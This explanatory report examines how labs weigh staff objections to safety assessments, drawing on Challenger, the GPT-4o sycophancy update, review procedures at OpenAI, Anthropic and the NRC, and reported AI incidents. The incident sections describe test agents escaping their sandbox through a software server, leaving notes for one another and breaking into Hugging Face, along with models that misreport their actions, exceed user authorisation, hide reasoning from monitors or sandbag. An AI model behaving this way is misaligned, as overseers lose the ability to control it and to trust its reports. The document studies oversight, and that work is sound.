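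Real harmful jobs are too rare to measure a change quickly, so the invented lab should plant some. Out of 200 planted jobs, the original check should stop about 160 and the version with the filter about 152. Planted jobs may be easier to spot than real ones, so the lab should vary them. It should also not read much into a difference of five or six, which could be due to chance. The lab should set a minimum acceptable result beforehand. If the minimum is 140, a filter that works as expected will fall short only about one time in fifty. If the result is lower, the lab should restore the original check while engineers, including any who had asked for the filter, find out what went wrong.

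## When engineers say an assessment or safeguard is too weak

An engineer who thinks a safeguard wastes her time can use dates to prove the delay, but one who thinks it is too weak is predicting something that hasn't happened yet, often from little data and close to a deadline. She may therefore be right even if she argues her case badly.

### The night before the Challenger launch

On 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, held a teleconference with NASA about launching Challenger the next morning. The forecast was below freezing. Rubber O-rings sealed the boosters' joints against hot gas, and the engineers thought cold rubber might not seal properly. One of them, Roger Boisjoly, had warned managers in a memo six months earlier that the seals could cause a catastrophe and loss of life, according to *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023).

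Thiokol at first recommended waiting until the temperature reached 53°F, the temperature of the coldest earlier launch. One NASA manager said he was appalled by the recommendation. Thiokol's managers then conferred in private, overruled their engineers and approved the launch. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds into its flight, and all seven people on board died.

Normally a contractor had to show NASA that a launch was safe. Boisjoly later told the presidential commission investigating the Challenger accident that this time the engineers had to prove the launch was unsafe. Whoever has the burden of proof usually loses when the evidence is limited, so giving it to the engineers nearly settled the decision.

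Earlier successes made the engineers' task harder. The engineers had found eroded O-rings after previous flights, but each shuttle had come home, and NASA came to see the damage as normal. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance. *Dysmemic Pressure* (2025) adds that Congress and the White House were pressing NASA hard to keep to its schedule. The successes were weaker evidence of safety than they seemed, because even after 24 safe flights out of 24, the chance of disaster could still have been as high as 12% per flight, at 95% confidence, and none of the 24 had taken off in such cold weather.

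The engineers also left out their best evidence, the flights without O-ring damage. That night's discussion compared the temperatures of only the seven flights that had come back with damaged O-rings. Those flights launched at 53°F to 75°F and show no clear pattern on their own, so a NASA manager could fairly reply that damage had occurred on warm days too. But the other 16 flights with usable records had no damage, and all launched at 66°F or above.

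| Launch temperature | Flights | Flights with O-ring damage |
|---|---|---|
| 63°F or below | 4 | 4 |
| 66°F or above | 19 | 3 |

If temperature had made no difference, the chance of the four coldest flights all being among the seven damaged ones would have been about one in 250.

Statisticians have since used these records to estimate the risk. *Synthetic Priors* (2026) puts the chance of damage to at least one O-ring at 87% for the launch temperature of 31°F, with a range of 62% to 99%. At 81°F the range is 4% to 30%. The estimate for 31°F partly reflects an assumption that damage was likely in such cold, but without that assumption it rises to 99%. Damage to an O-ring doesn't necessarily destroy a shuttle, and seven crews had already returned safely on flights with damaged O-rings. In *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle* (1989), Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley put the chance that a joint would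 fail catastrophically at 13% or more for 31°F and about 2% for 60°F.

Both studies were done after the accident, and both extrapolate, since 31°F is 22 degrees colder than any earlier launch. But if the second is roughly right, waiting for a warmer day would have lowered the risk by about 11 percentage points. Waiting would then have been worth it if losing the shuttle and its crew was more than about nine times as bad as a postponement.

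The NASA managers had good answers to the argument they heard. If one of them had asked about the flights without damage, somebody could have drawn up the table above that evening. A head of safety who receives a weak argument for a serious claim should look for the evidence that would settle it, because the objector may not know which of her facts matter.

### The GPT-4o update that felt "slightly off"

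In April 2025, OpenAI prepared an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. Some of the expert testers who talk to each new version before release thought this one "felt" slightly off. But it generally did well on automated tests and in A/B tests, in which a small number of users try the new version. OpenAI chose to rely on these results over its testers' impressions and launched the update.

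The new version turned out to be sycophantic. It flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished the rollout on a Friday, changed the model's system prompt on Sunday night, and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI admits that launching was the wrong decision and that it should have paid closer attention to the testers.

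Their objection was even vaguer than the one at Thiokol. None of them explicitly reported sycophancy, and some were more worried about changes in tone and style. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of its pre-launch tests measured it.

The favourable numbers were also weaker evidence than they looked, because OpenAI's A/B tests counted the same kind of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that it had partly trained the update on. If people tend to give a thumbs-up to flattery, training on those ratings will make the model more flattering, and the A/B test will then show that people like it. The testers judged the model against OpenAI's own description of how it should behave, so their impressions didn't share this bias.

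OpenAI has since promised to treat behaviour problems, such as deception and unreliability, as reasons to block a launch based on testers' impressions, even if the A/B tests look good. Whether this rule is sensible depends on how often testers feel uneasy about versions that turn out fine, which OpenAI hasn't published. The company had made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, and the testers' unease in April meant much more if they had complained about only that update than if they had complained about all five.

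### The warnings about monitoring at OpenAI

The two OpenAI employees who e-mailed executives about poor monitoring told reporters that the company added no security protocols in response, according to DT Next. Employees had also asked about vulnerabilities in software that OpenAI used to manage day-to-day safety, and said that the company dismissed their questions or acted too slowly. Drew Pusateri, a spokesman, replied that OpenAI takes such concerns seriously and has internal channels for them, but recognizes "a need to move faster". His published remarks don't address the e-mails.

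Later events support the employees' main claim. According to OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face attack, the company had long monitored its models' chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works. But it had concentrated on models that staff used for coding and not on research workloads, such as the tests from which the agents escaped. OpenAI ran those tests without its usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. That is a good reason to switch off a filter that blocks dangerous requests, but a poor reason to go without a monitor, since a monitor can watch a model without limiting it.

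OpenAI's staff did notice some of what was happening, so poor monitoring doesn't explain everything. The agents got out through Artifactory, a server that supplied software to their sandboxes, much as in the invented engineer's lab. They also used it as a message board, leaving notes for one another.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Reached the internet through a flaw in Artifactory | Around this time, a team saw agents using the message board and reaching the internet |
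| 27 June | Scanned the internal network | Staff investigated an alarm, traced it to a cybersecurity test and advised that the test need not stop |
| 4–5 July | Overloaded Artifactory, having already taken administrator control of it | Took the server offline and blocked the routes it had found |
| 7 July | Resumed cybersecurity tests | Had allowed the tests to restart |
| 8–13 July | Found another way out and broke into Hugging Face | Did not know about the break-in |
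| 19–20 July | Took over more of OpenAI's own systems | Investigated an alarm, linked its agents to the attack and stopped the test |

No published account describes the monitoring the two employees wanted, so nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether it would have caught the attack. The closest evidence is OpenAI's claim that a different system, the chain-of-thought monitoring it had in place by late August, would have caught the early activity and paged its security team more than a day before the break-in.

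That claim is plausible, since the agents often wrote openly about what they were trying to do. But OpenAI improved its detection methods after studying this attack, so those methods should be good at recognizing it, and the company doesn't report how many false alarms they produce. No independent reviewer has covered the whole period either. Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another research organisation, to examine only 7 to 13 July.

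A timely alert might not have prevented the break-in. Staff were paged on 27 June, two weeks before it happened, and let the test continue. According to OpenAI, its incident-response leaders still hadn't understood the significance of the message board in early July. OpenAI's later 30-minute limit for ruling out a serious alarm may therefore matter more than the new monitors. The limit puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue, whereas at Thiokol it fell on the engineers who objected.

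Outsiders had raised a related objection in February. They claimed that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model with High cyber capability, without the safeguards against misaligned behaviour that its Preparedness Framework required. OpenAI replied that the framework required them only for models that could also work independently for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability. After the Hugging Face attack, in which agents worked independently for days, Tyler Johnson of the Midas Project, speaking to Fortune, asked where the safeguards were now.

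The attack doesn't prove that the February objection was right, because it involved different models. But OpenAI had named a condition under which the objectors would be right, and it should then have tested each new model for that condition. A lab that rejects an objection because a danger hasn't yet appeared needs someone to watch for that danger.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Internal tests had found that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes gave a false account of what it had done. It also went beyond what users had authorised without asking them (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

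The model wrote better than its predecessor and was less likely to stop before finishing a task, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model*. These improvements may be connected to the faults, since a model that keeps going when it meets an obstacle may also keep going when it should ask permission. Jain described the choice as a trade-off.

Researchers at OpenAI raised concerns about the model, but it isn't clear from the published accounts whether anyone argued for releasing it anyway, so we can't learn much from the episode about how the company treats objections its leaders don't want to hear. It does suggest that an objection backed by test results can stop a launch a few weeks beforehand, whereas the GPT-4o testers had only an impression.

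Nobody will find out whether the decision was right, because an unreleased model's effect on the public can't be observed. According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, OpenAI plans to investigate the cause of the deception and use the same base model for later versions of GPT-6. Tracing the deception to a specific part of the training would support the decision, but if later tests can't reproduce it, the company may have given up a useful product over a fluke.

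### When staff doubt the tests themselves

Astra's testers trusted their tests, but other employees doubt that tests can still reveal how the most advanced models behave. *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026), a November Axios report, cites more than two dozen people familiar with internal debates at OpenAI and Anthropic, who said that many employees no longer believe their companies can safely release their most powerful internal models. Some of these models reportedly recognize that people are watching them and then hide their reasoning or write a misleading version for the monitors.

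A good test result can't answer this objection, because a model that recognizes a test would produce one anyway. Suppose a lab thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerous. A safe model passes its test 95% of the time and a dangerous one 30% of the time, so a pass reduces the chance of danger to about 3%. Now suppose that a dangerous model recognizes 80% of tests and behaves like a safe one on those. It will pass 82% of the time, so the same pass will reduce the chance of danger only to about 9%.

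Staff who object that a model cheats less when it recognizes a test can check this with an experiment. They could give the model pairs of tasks that offer the same chance to cheat, one written like a test and the other copied from ordinary work. If it cheats more on the ordinary work, they are right about that model. If it cheats equally often on both, they may be wrong, or the model may have recognized both as tests.

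Recent evidence suggests that tests still catch some bad behaviour. In the Hugging Face attack, the agents wrote explicitly about deceiving the test's scoring system, and OpenAI's internal tests caught GPT-6.1 Astra misreporting its own actions. But tests that find deception in some models can miss it in others, and nobody can count the misses. Some people speaking on the record also support this worry. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI did release, performs better than earlier models but is also better at avoiding monitoring.

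Some insiders believe researchers can solve the problem of control, while others want companies to stop training new models altogether. Mills doesn't give the optimists' reasons, so readers can't compare the two arguments. Companies could also keep their most capable models in-house and offer outsiders limited access, but researchers warn that internal testing and use are risky too, according to Business Today's *Stop training new models*.

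An OpenAI spokesperson told Mills that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson agreed that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe" and said the company had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026) reports that in August, Anthropic had already raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" and said it did not plan to release a stronger internal model. These replies show that both companies take the danger seriously, but neither spokesperson explained why anyone should trust the tests.

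The report's sources are anonymous. Employees have good reasons to withhold their names, and a reporter can check who they are, but readers can't tell how many of the two dozen work at the companies, how many have tested the models themselves, or how many of their colleagues disagree. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* also notes that the report contains no response from executives to the claim that they might put profit before safety. The report is good evidence that a serious dispute exists inside both companies, but much weaker evidence about what the models do. A lab's leaders shouldn't rely on it, because they can question their own staff and read the logs.

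### How much an objection should count

In each of these cases, the people in charge had to decide whether an objection justified a delay. An invented example shows what the decision depends on. A lab is about to release a model, and from experience it thinks there is a 5% chance its safety assessment is badly wrong. Its specialists object to 60% of badly wrong assessments and 10% of sound ones.

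Out of 1,000 assessments, 50 would be badly wrong, and the specialists would object to 30 of those 50. They would also object to 95 of the 950 sound ones. That makes 125 objections, of which 30 are correct, so an objection raises the chance that the assessment is badly wrong from 5% to 24%. If the specialists don't object, the chance falls to about 2.3%.

Suppose that delaying the release to check the assessment does 1 unit of harm, that releasing a model with a bad assessment does 20 units, and that the check finds 70% of bad assessments in time. After an objection, the expected benefit of a delay is 24% × 70% × 20, or about 3.4 units, which is well above the harm from delaying. Without an objection, the expected benefit is 0.3 units, which is below it.

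If the specialists were much more nervous and objected to half of all sound assessments, they would raise 475 false alarms for every 30 correct ones.

| Situation | Chance the assessment is badly wrong | Benefit of a delay that costs 1 |
|---|---|---|
| No objection from the first group of specialists | 2.3% | 0.3 |
| Objection from the first group | 24% | 3.4 |
| Objection from the nervous group | 5.9% | 0.8 |

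An objection from the nervous group doesn't justify a delay, even though these specialists catch as many bad assessments as the first group. Delaying breaks even when specialists object to about 41% of sound assessments. To judge how seriously to take objections, a lab therefore needs to know how often its specialists object to sound assessments, and it can't learn this from investigations of disasters.

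The example generously assumes that every bad assessment the lab misses leads to harm. If only one in five did, a delay after an objection from the first group would be worth about 0.7 units, and the lab should go ahead without it. The delay also has to include a real check of the disputed test, or the lab loses two weeks and finds nothing. But the check needn't be very good. After an objection from the first group, finding just over a fifth of bad assessments is enough to justify the delay.

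Nobody at a real lab knows these numbers precisely, but arguing about them is still useful. A head of safety and an executive who disagree over a delay can find out whether they disagree about the objector's reliability, the harm, or the downsides of waiting.

### Ten objectors with one source

Suppose one objection raises the chance of a bad assessment to 24%. If ten specialists had reached their conclusions separately, a second objection would raise the chance to 65%, a third would raise it to 92%, and all ten would make a bad assessment nearly certain.

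But suppose one tester sees something odd in a log and writes a memo, and nine colleagues read it and sign a letter. They would have signed even if she had misread the log, so their signatures add almost nothing and the chance stays near 24%. The signatures add a little if some of the nine know enough about the test to have spotted an obvious mistake, and a good deal more if any of them checked the log themselves.

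This applies to the Axios report too. Its two dozen people would be very strong evidence if each had watched a different model hide its reasoning, but would amount to about one witness if they had all heard about the same experiment at a staff meeting. It's unclear from the report which is closer to what happened.

The head of safety should ask objectors what they saw themselves and what they heard from others. Two engineers who found the same fault in different logs should worry her more than a petition with fifty names. She also needs to know how many people have lost confidence in the assessment, and she can learn that from a petition.

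Agreement among people who approve of a measure needs the same scrutiny. If five executives all rely on one favourable test report, their agreement is also little more evidence than one executive's opinion. The GPT-4o update did well in A/B tests, but the users who took part probably shared a liking for flattery.

### The case for overruling an objection

Leaders should sometimes overrule engineers who say a safeguard is too weak, because an engineer may have seen only part of the evidence. For example, a tester who finds that a filter misses one attack in ten may not know that a second filter, run by another team, catches nearly all of the attacks the first one misses. An executive who overrules her should be able to name the second filter and, unless there is a security reason not to, show her the results. An executive who can say only that leadership sees the bigger picture may be missing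 evidence that the tester has.

Besides costing money, a delay can leave customers using an older model with weaker protections, or hold up safety research. A lab also can't let every objection stop a release. Suppose 20 specialists independently review each release, and each objects to 10% of the releases whose assessments are sound. About 88% of those releases would draw at least one objection. If one objection were enough to cause a delay, the lab would delay almost every release, and people would soon feel pressure to keep their doubts to themselves.

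The strongest reason for caution in drawing conclusions from Challenger and the Hugging Face attack is that people study them because they ended badly. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026), which draws lessons for AI labs from Challenger and other failures, acknowledges that its cases show how such failures happen but not how often. Investigators publish long reports on disasters, but organisations that ignore warnings and avoid disaster rarely publish anything about those warnings.

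The invented lab shows how misleading this can be. If it overruled every objection from its first group of specialists, 50 of its 1,000 releases would cause harm. Investigators would find that somebody had objected to 30 of those 50, and readers of their reports would conclude that the lab should have listened. The reports would leave out the 95 releases that went well despite an objection, so readers couldn't learn that more than three-quarters of the objections were false alarms.

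Hindsight also affects how people judge individual decisions. OpenAI concedes that "with the benefit of hindsight" some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. On 27 June, the on-call staff saw agents behaving like hackers during a hacking test, and such tests must often look alarming. Their decision to let the test run would be easier to judge if OpenAI had published how many similar alarms they had investigated that month and how many were harmless. The decision to restart tests on 7 July is harder to defend. By then staff knew that agents had taken control of a server, and they had closed the routes the agents had used without finding out why the agents kept looking for new ones.

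Ignoring objections is still unsafe. In the example, the lab should delay even though 24% is far below even odds. Leaders often tell an objector that she is probably wrong, and they are often correct, but that alone doesn't justify going ahead.

A lab can rely less on famous cases by keeping its own records. For every objection, including those it overrules, it can note what the objector predicted and what happened. After fifty or so objections, it would have a rough idea of how often its specialists object to sound assessments. It should treat the figures cautiously, because a fault that hasn't caused harm yet would look like a false alarm.

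### What should change a measure

An engineer's objection can be reason enough to check an assessment or safeguard, but the head of safety needs more than a competent person's worry before changing a threshold, adding a safeguard or stopping a release.

She should look first for a specific mechanism. An engineer might say that the sandbox fetches software from a server with an outside connection, and that a model can run commands on that server. She can verify those three facts in an afternoon, whereas "this sandbox feels unsafe" gives her nothing to inspect. If all three are true, she should change the check, even if no model has ever escaped that way. The Thiokol engineers had a mechanism, the stiffening of rubber in the cold, which is one reason their objection deserved more than a demand for proof.

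An objector who can't explain the mechanism can make a checkable prediction instead. The GPT-4o testers couldn't say what was wrong, but OpenAI could have asked them to pick out the conversations that bothered them, then shown other testers unlabeled answers from the old and new versions. If those testers had also disliked the new version's answers, the company would have had a result to weigh against its A/B tests. The two sides should agree beforehand on what result would change the decision, so that neither can explain away a result it doesn't like.

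The head of safety should also ask whether the objector has evidence that the assessors didn't use. An engineer who is frightened by the published test scores may have a different view of acceptable risk, and how much risk to accept is a question for the people with authority over it. But an engineer with logs from a run the assessors never saw could show that the assessment is wrong. For example, in May a team at OpenAI saw agents reach the internet. Anyone deciding in July whether the sandboxes were secure enough to restart tests needed to know that.

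An objector needs less evidence to justify a delay when the harm can't be undone, even though she is no more likely to be right. OpenAI could restore the old GPT-4o in about a day, but it couldn't take back advice that people had already followed. Nobody could reverse the exposure of Hugging Face's private code to OpenAI's agents, or bring back Challenger's crew. In the invented example, a delay is worthwhile once the chance of a bad assessment exceeds about 7%. If the harm were ten times greater, that threshold would fall to 0.7%, and even an objection from the nervous specialists would justify a delay. A delay would also be justified when nobody in the first group objects, because the chance of a bad assessment is still 2.3%. For harm on that scale, the lab should schedule the extra check from the start, so that it doesn't depend on anyone speaking up.

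## Who reviews a disputed decision, and by what standard

The head of safety can check most objections herself, but somebody else should review an objection to one of her decisions. The outcome will depend on the standard of review, which is the question the reviewer has to answer: whether anyone broke a rule, whether the right people made the decision properly, or whether the objector is right. An engineer who is right about a model can still lose if the reviewer only has to look for a broken rule.

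Suppose the invented lab tests whether a new model can break into computers. The model solves 12 of 40 tasks, and the lab would restrict it if it solved 20. A tester objects that the test understated the model's ability by allowing only one try at each task. If the model has a one-in-ten chance of success per try on 14 of the 28 tasks it failed, ten tries at each would add about nine successes and bring the total to about 21. Allowing ten tries is fair if attackers can see when an attempt has failed and start again, which they often can.

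A reviewer checking whether the lab broke a rule would read its testing policy and might find no minimum number of tries. A reviewer examining the process would ask whether the people who approved the assessment knew there had been only one try. Only a reviewer deciding whether the tester is right would need to rerun the test.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic review concerns

At OpenAI, misconduct investigators check whether anyone broke the law or company policy. The Compliance team reviews safety concerns, and it checks whether the right people have enough information to decide.

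Anthropic has a formal channel for reports that it hasn't followed its Responsible Scaling Policy, and it published a separate policy on these reports in December 2025. According to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), other kinds of wrongdoing fall under policies that Anthropic had not made public. AIWI campaigns for AI companies to publish such documents.

The table compares OpenAI's two routes with the channel in Anthropic's scaling policy of July 2026.

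| | OpenAI, safety concern | OpenAI, misconduct | Anthropic, breach of the scaling policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where to start | Ordinary discussion; Compliance or the Integrity Line at any time | A manager, HR, Legal, Compliance, the Integrity Line and others | The Responsible Scaling Officer, or an executive who doesn't report to that officer |
| Anonymous reports | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Who looks into it | Compliance, with subject experts | Usually Compliance, Employee Relations or a security team | No named investigator |
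| Deadline | None | Acknowledgement in 2 business days and an update within 30 days, in normal circumstances | "Promptly" |
| What reaches the board | Concerns that reviewers decide to escalate | Serious allegations, at the company's discretion | A quarterly update on all reports, and prompt notice of proven breaches with a material safety risk |
| What the objector hears | That the review is over, and the outcome "to the extent appropriate" | The outcome, within privacy and legal limits | No promise in the scaling policy |

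OpenAI's Integrity Line has taken reports around the clock since April 2024, according to OpenAI (2026). Compliance staff can exchange messages with an anonymous reporter through it, and OpenAI says it has no access to metadata that would identify the reporter. The messaging is useful for technical objections, because a reviewer will nearly always have a follow-up question.

At OpenAI, an employee who reports a false expense claim should get an update within 30 days, but there is no deadline for answering an employee who thinks a model due out next week is dangerous. The Compliance team is supposed to help get concerns considered promptly, and it may well act within hours when a release is close. But a tester who doesn't know when she will get an answer can't tell whether to wait for it or go to someone else.

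Anthropic's board gets an update on every report of noncompliance, even those the company couldn't substantiate, so one executive can't keep a report from the directors by dismissing it. AIWI describes an earlier process in which reports went to the Responsible Scaling Officer, and reports about that officer went to Anthropic's president. The officer could have received complaints about risk assessments he had helped to approve. Staff can now send reports to another executive instead, and a board member must be among the recipients when a report concerns the officer's own conduct.

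### What each standard misses

The tester's objection would probably fail as a report of noncompliance at Anthropic. Until October 2024, the company's policy set a figure, 1% of compute, for drawing out a model's abilities. Anthropic replaced it with a general requirement to match the effort it would expect from adversaries. The current policy requires "significant effort" in investigating the case for risk. A tester could have proved a breach of the 1% rule by showing that her colleagues used 0.4%, but she would struggle to prove that their effort wasn't significant.

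Anthropic had a sensible reason for the change, since specific methods go out of date. The change also means that a reviewer looking for breaches will find fewer, even if the tests are just as weak. Anthropic pays for an outside review of its compliance about once a year, but that review also checks whether the company followed its procedures, not whether its conclusions were right.

A tester at Anthropic would do better to criticise the Risk Report when the company asks staff for feedback. Her criticism would go to the chief executive, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, although nobody has to answer it point by point. She would also need to see the relevant passage. In July 2026, Anthropic stopped promising the full report to all staff with regular clearance and promised it to at least 200 employees instead. Others with regular clearance get a version with minimal redactions.

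OpenAI's standard would help the tester if the people who approved the assessment didn't know about the single try. The Compliance team could take her concern to senior leadership, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's safety committee. Bad decisions often result from missing information, as with the Challenger launch. The officials who gave final approval never learned that the contractor's engineers had recommended waiting. A reviewer applying OpenAI's standard should have caught that omission.

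Decision-makers can be well informed and still be wrong. OpenAI knew that some testers disliked the GPT-4o update and launched it anyway. The two employees who warned about poor monitoring wrote directly to top executives. A reviewer who checked only whether the right people had the information could have closed both cases without finding the fault. Under OpenAI's policy, Compliance can end a review this way if it finds that a concern raises a business or policy decision and that the appropriate people are involved in it.

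The standard is still reasonable for a compliance team, whose members usually can't judge how many tries a cybersecurity test needs. It also stops an employee from reopening every decision she dislikes. But after such a review, an employee may hear that the company has considered her concern when nobody has found out whether it is true.

Other companies have published less. In December 2025, AIWI found that Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Mistral had released no whistleblowing policy or only fragments of one. They may have good internal procedures, but outsiders can't tell what their reviewers have to decide. AIWI also wants companies to report how many concerns they receive, how many are anonymous and how often retaliation follows.

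### The published reviews of Anthropic's sabotage report

Anthropic has also tried requiring reviewers to say whether they agreed with an assessment. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assessed the risk of sabotage by Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4, meaning that the model might act on its own, against its developers' wishes, in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. The report concluded that the risk was very low but not completely negligible. Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger of Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team wrote an internal review, METR wrote an outside one, and Anthropic published both.

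METR asked for evidence that wasn't in the report, including how Anthropic had checked the accuracy of its monitors and whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report. It then stated whether it agreed with each of Anthropic's main claims, whether the reasoning was sound, and whether the report gave enough information. It classified its criticisms by whether they could change the overall conclusion.

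One of these criticisms closely resembles the invented tester's. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4 often makes clear errors on tasks that take more than tens of minutes. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR replied that the model might reliably complete hour-long software tasks with much more expensive support, such as software that runs it 1,000 times and takes a vote among the answers. METR called this a minor issue because such a setup would be costly and impractical, and reliability on hour-long tasks would still be far below what dangerous sabotage requires. An objector can learn much more from that reply than from a notice that the review is over, because it explains why the conclusion holds even if she is right about the test.

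METR also questioned whether the model might be sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on tests. Anthropic thought this would rarely help a model with bad intentions, since people give a weak model less to do. METR disagreed, because a model could hide its progress while it waited for a better opportunity. Its most serious disagreement was about hidden reasoning, because it thought Opus 4 could in theory pursue bad goals "instinctually", without writing its reasoning down where a monitor could read it. METR considered this unlikely, but the possibility slightly lowered its confidence in the report.

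Bowman and colleagues write that the reviews led them to substantially revise their account of how sabotage could happen, and that what they learned supported changes to training meant to make models' written reasoning more faithful and easier to monitor. An earlier version of METR's review listed 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones, and the final version lists 3 and 9. At least 11 of the original 23 were gone by publication, and probably more, since some of the final 12 were new. Clearer wording may have removed some of them without making any model safer.

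The report team did not accept every criticism, and it thought more discussion could have resolved some disagreements. It published anyway so that readers could see where the three groups differed. That was a good decision, because seeking agreement for longer would have delayed the report and might have produced vaguer wording that everyone could accept.

But the exercise was an easy test of the procedure. Anthropic (2025) had already determined that Opus 4 didn't cross the threshold that would have required such a report, and the model was in public use, so no release depended on the answer. The internal reviewers also agreed with the main conclusion, though they "disagreed on some of our framings", as one of the report's authors says in the talk *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*. Nobody yet knows what Anthropic would do if reviewers told it that a profitable new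 model was too dangerous.

A review can also come too late. Anthropic planned to publish its sabotage report on a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, shortly after launch. METR (2026) published its review on 12 March, about a month after the 11 February version of the report. By then METR had also reviewed a revised version, and it expected Anthropic to update the public report to match. Readers therefore got a better report only after customers already had the model.

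Anthropic's current policy requires a full outside review only when a Risk Report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automating AI research and the public version leaves out information that readers would need to judge the risk. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic and have 30 days to comment. The Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the choice of reviewers and can request a review at any time. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi (2026) wrote that the Trust had not requested one for the August 2026 report and thought it should at least do so next time.

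### Independent panels at the US nuclear regulator

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates nuclear power plants, has a formal procedure for staff who think one of its established positions is wrong. Its *NRC Differing Professional Opinion Program* (2023) describes each step.

An employee normally tries informal discussion first. If that fails, she submits a form explaining the agency's position, her own view, what could happen if the agency doesn't adopt her view, and what she would do instead. She can keep her identity confidential by asking a manager to submit the form for her, but an anonymous objection has to go through a different programme. An official screens the form and may arrange for her to meet the person who will decide, to see whether they can agree without a panel.

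If they can't, the agency appoints a panel, usually of three people. If the objector suggests candidates, the agency picks one member from her list. The chair is normally a senior person from another office, and as far as possible nobody on the panel should have helped form the disputed position. The panel and the objector agree on a short summary of the issues, so that the review addresses the concerns she raised. The panel can interview people, search records and consult outside experts. The objector's qualifications and possible motives should not influence its review.

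The panel then writes a report, and a senior manager makes the decision. The manager must explain it in enough detail for an independent reader to follow the reasoning. The objector can appeal to the agency's executive director or, for some offices, to the commissioners who run the agency. The agency tells her about any follow-up work and keeps the case file for 30 years. Meanwhile, she must carry out tasks that follow from the decision she opposes.

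This gives the invented tester most of what she needs. Three qualified people, one of whom could be someone she trusts, would have to consider whether the test was good enough. But the panel only advises. The head of the office that issued the disputed document, or a deputy, normally makes the decision and may have approved the document. The decision is therefore not independent, although the written explanation and the appeal make the panel's finding harder to ignore.

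The procedure is also slow. The agency aims to finish within 135 business days, about six months. That allows 10 days for screening, 10 for informal resolution, 10 for appointing a panel, 75 for its report and 30 for the decision. The objector then has up to 15 business days to file an appeal, which can take another 77. A case that goes to appeal can take more than ten months even if the agency meets every target.

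*Differing Views Program Improvement Project* (Harrison, 2018) reviewed this procedure and a similar one for draft documents, and collected more than 400 concerns from people inside and outside the agency. The agency's tracking data confirmed the complaints about delay but could not confirm or refute the others, such as doubts about reviewers' objectivity. Improving the procedure was still on the agenda in June 2025 at a workshop that the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025), a think tank, held for former commissioners, managers and staff.

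Harrison warned against judging the procedures by how many objections they attract. The number may rise because staff trust the procedures more, or because managers have stopped listening to staff informally. The success rate of objections is also ambiguous, since a panel that rejects 95% of them may be biased or may be hearing weak ones. An agency would learn more by checking, some years later, whether the rejected objectors were right.

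People interviewed for Harrison's review largely agreed that the agency would keep the procedures even if they never changed a decision, because it values giving staff a formal hearing. That is a good reason for an employer to have such a procedure, but a lab that wants to know whether its model can break into computers also needs the hearing to produce a correct answer.

### NASA's chain of command and the internet's standards body

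NASA lets an engineer who strongly disagrees with a decision register a dissenting opinion. Both sides then present their positions to the next manager up. If the engineer still disagrees with that manager's decision, the dispute can continue up the chain, in principle as far as the head of the agency.

Taking a dispute up the management chain can be much quicker than convening a panel, because it needs only a manager with an hour to spare and a clear statement of the disagreement. It also reaches people who can delay a launch. But the managers all work in the same hierarchy, and they may all want the launch to go ahead. NASA tries to limit this problem by separating authority over technical matters from authority over a programme's budget and schedule, so that an engineer's objection doesn't depend entirely on a manager with a deadline. Harrison also found that NASA had an ombudsman and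 accepted anonymous dissent.

By contrast, working groups at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet, decide by "rough consensus". RFC 7282, a 2014 guide to the method, explains that a chair should ask whether the group has dealt with each objection, rather than count supporters. If one person out of a hundred points out that a design will fail on slow networks, the other 99 have to change the design, show that she is mistaken, or explain why the failure is acceptable given the design's advantages.

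The objector doesn't have to be satisfied with the answer, which is why the consensus is only rough. She can appeal if she thinks the chair misjudged the discussion. The method suits volunteers who discuss public documents on open mailing lists and can usually take months to settle a question. A lab can't publish details of an unreleased model's hacking ability and wait for comments, but it can still require people to answer an objection on its merits.

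None of this shows that the procedures improve decisions at any of the three agencies. Harrison's comparison found that NASA, the Federal Aviation Administration and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) all evaluated their dissent procedures only through staff surveys. These surveys can show whether staff felt heard, but staff often can't tell whether the agency reached the right answer.

### Who has to decide whether the tester is right

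The tester's objection to the single try would meet a different question under each procedure.

| Procedure | What the reviewer has to decide | Must the reviewer decide whether the test fell short? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, safety concern | Whether the right people have sufficient information | No |
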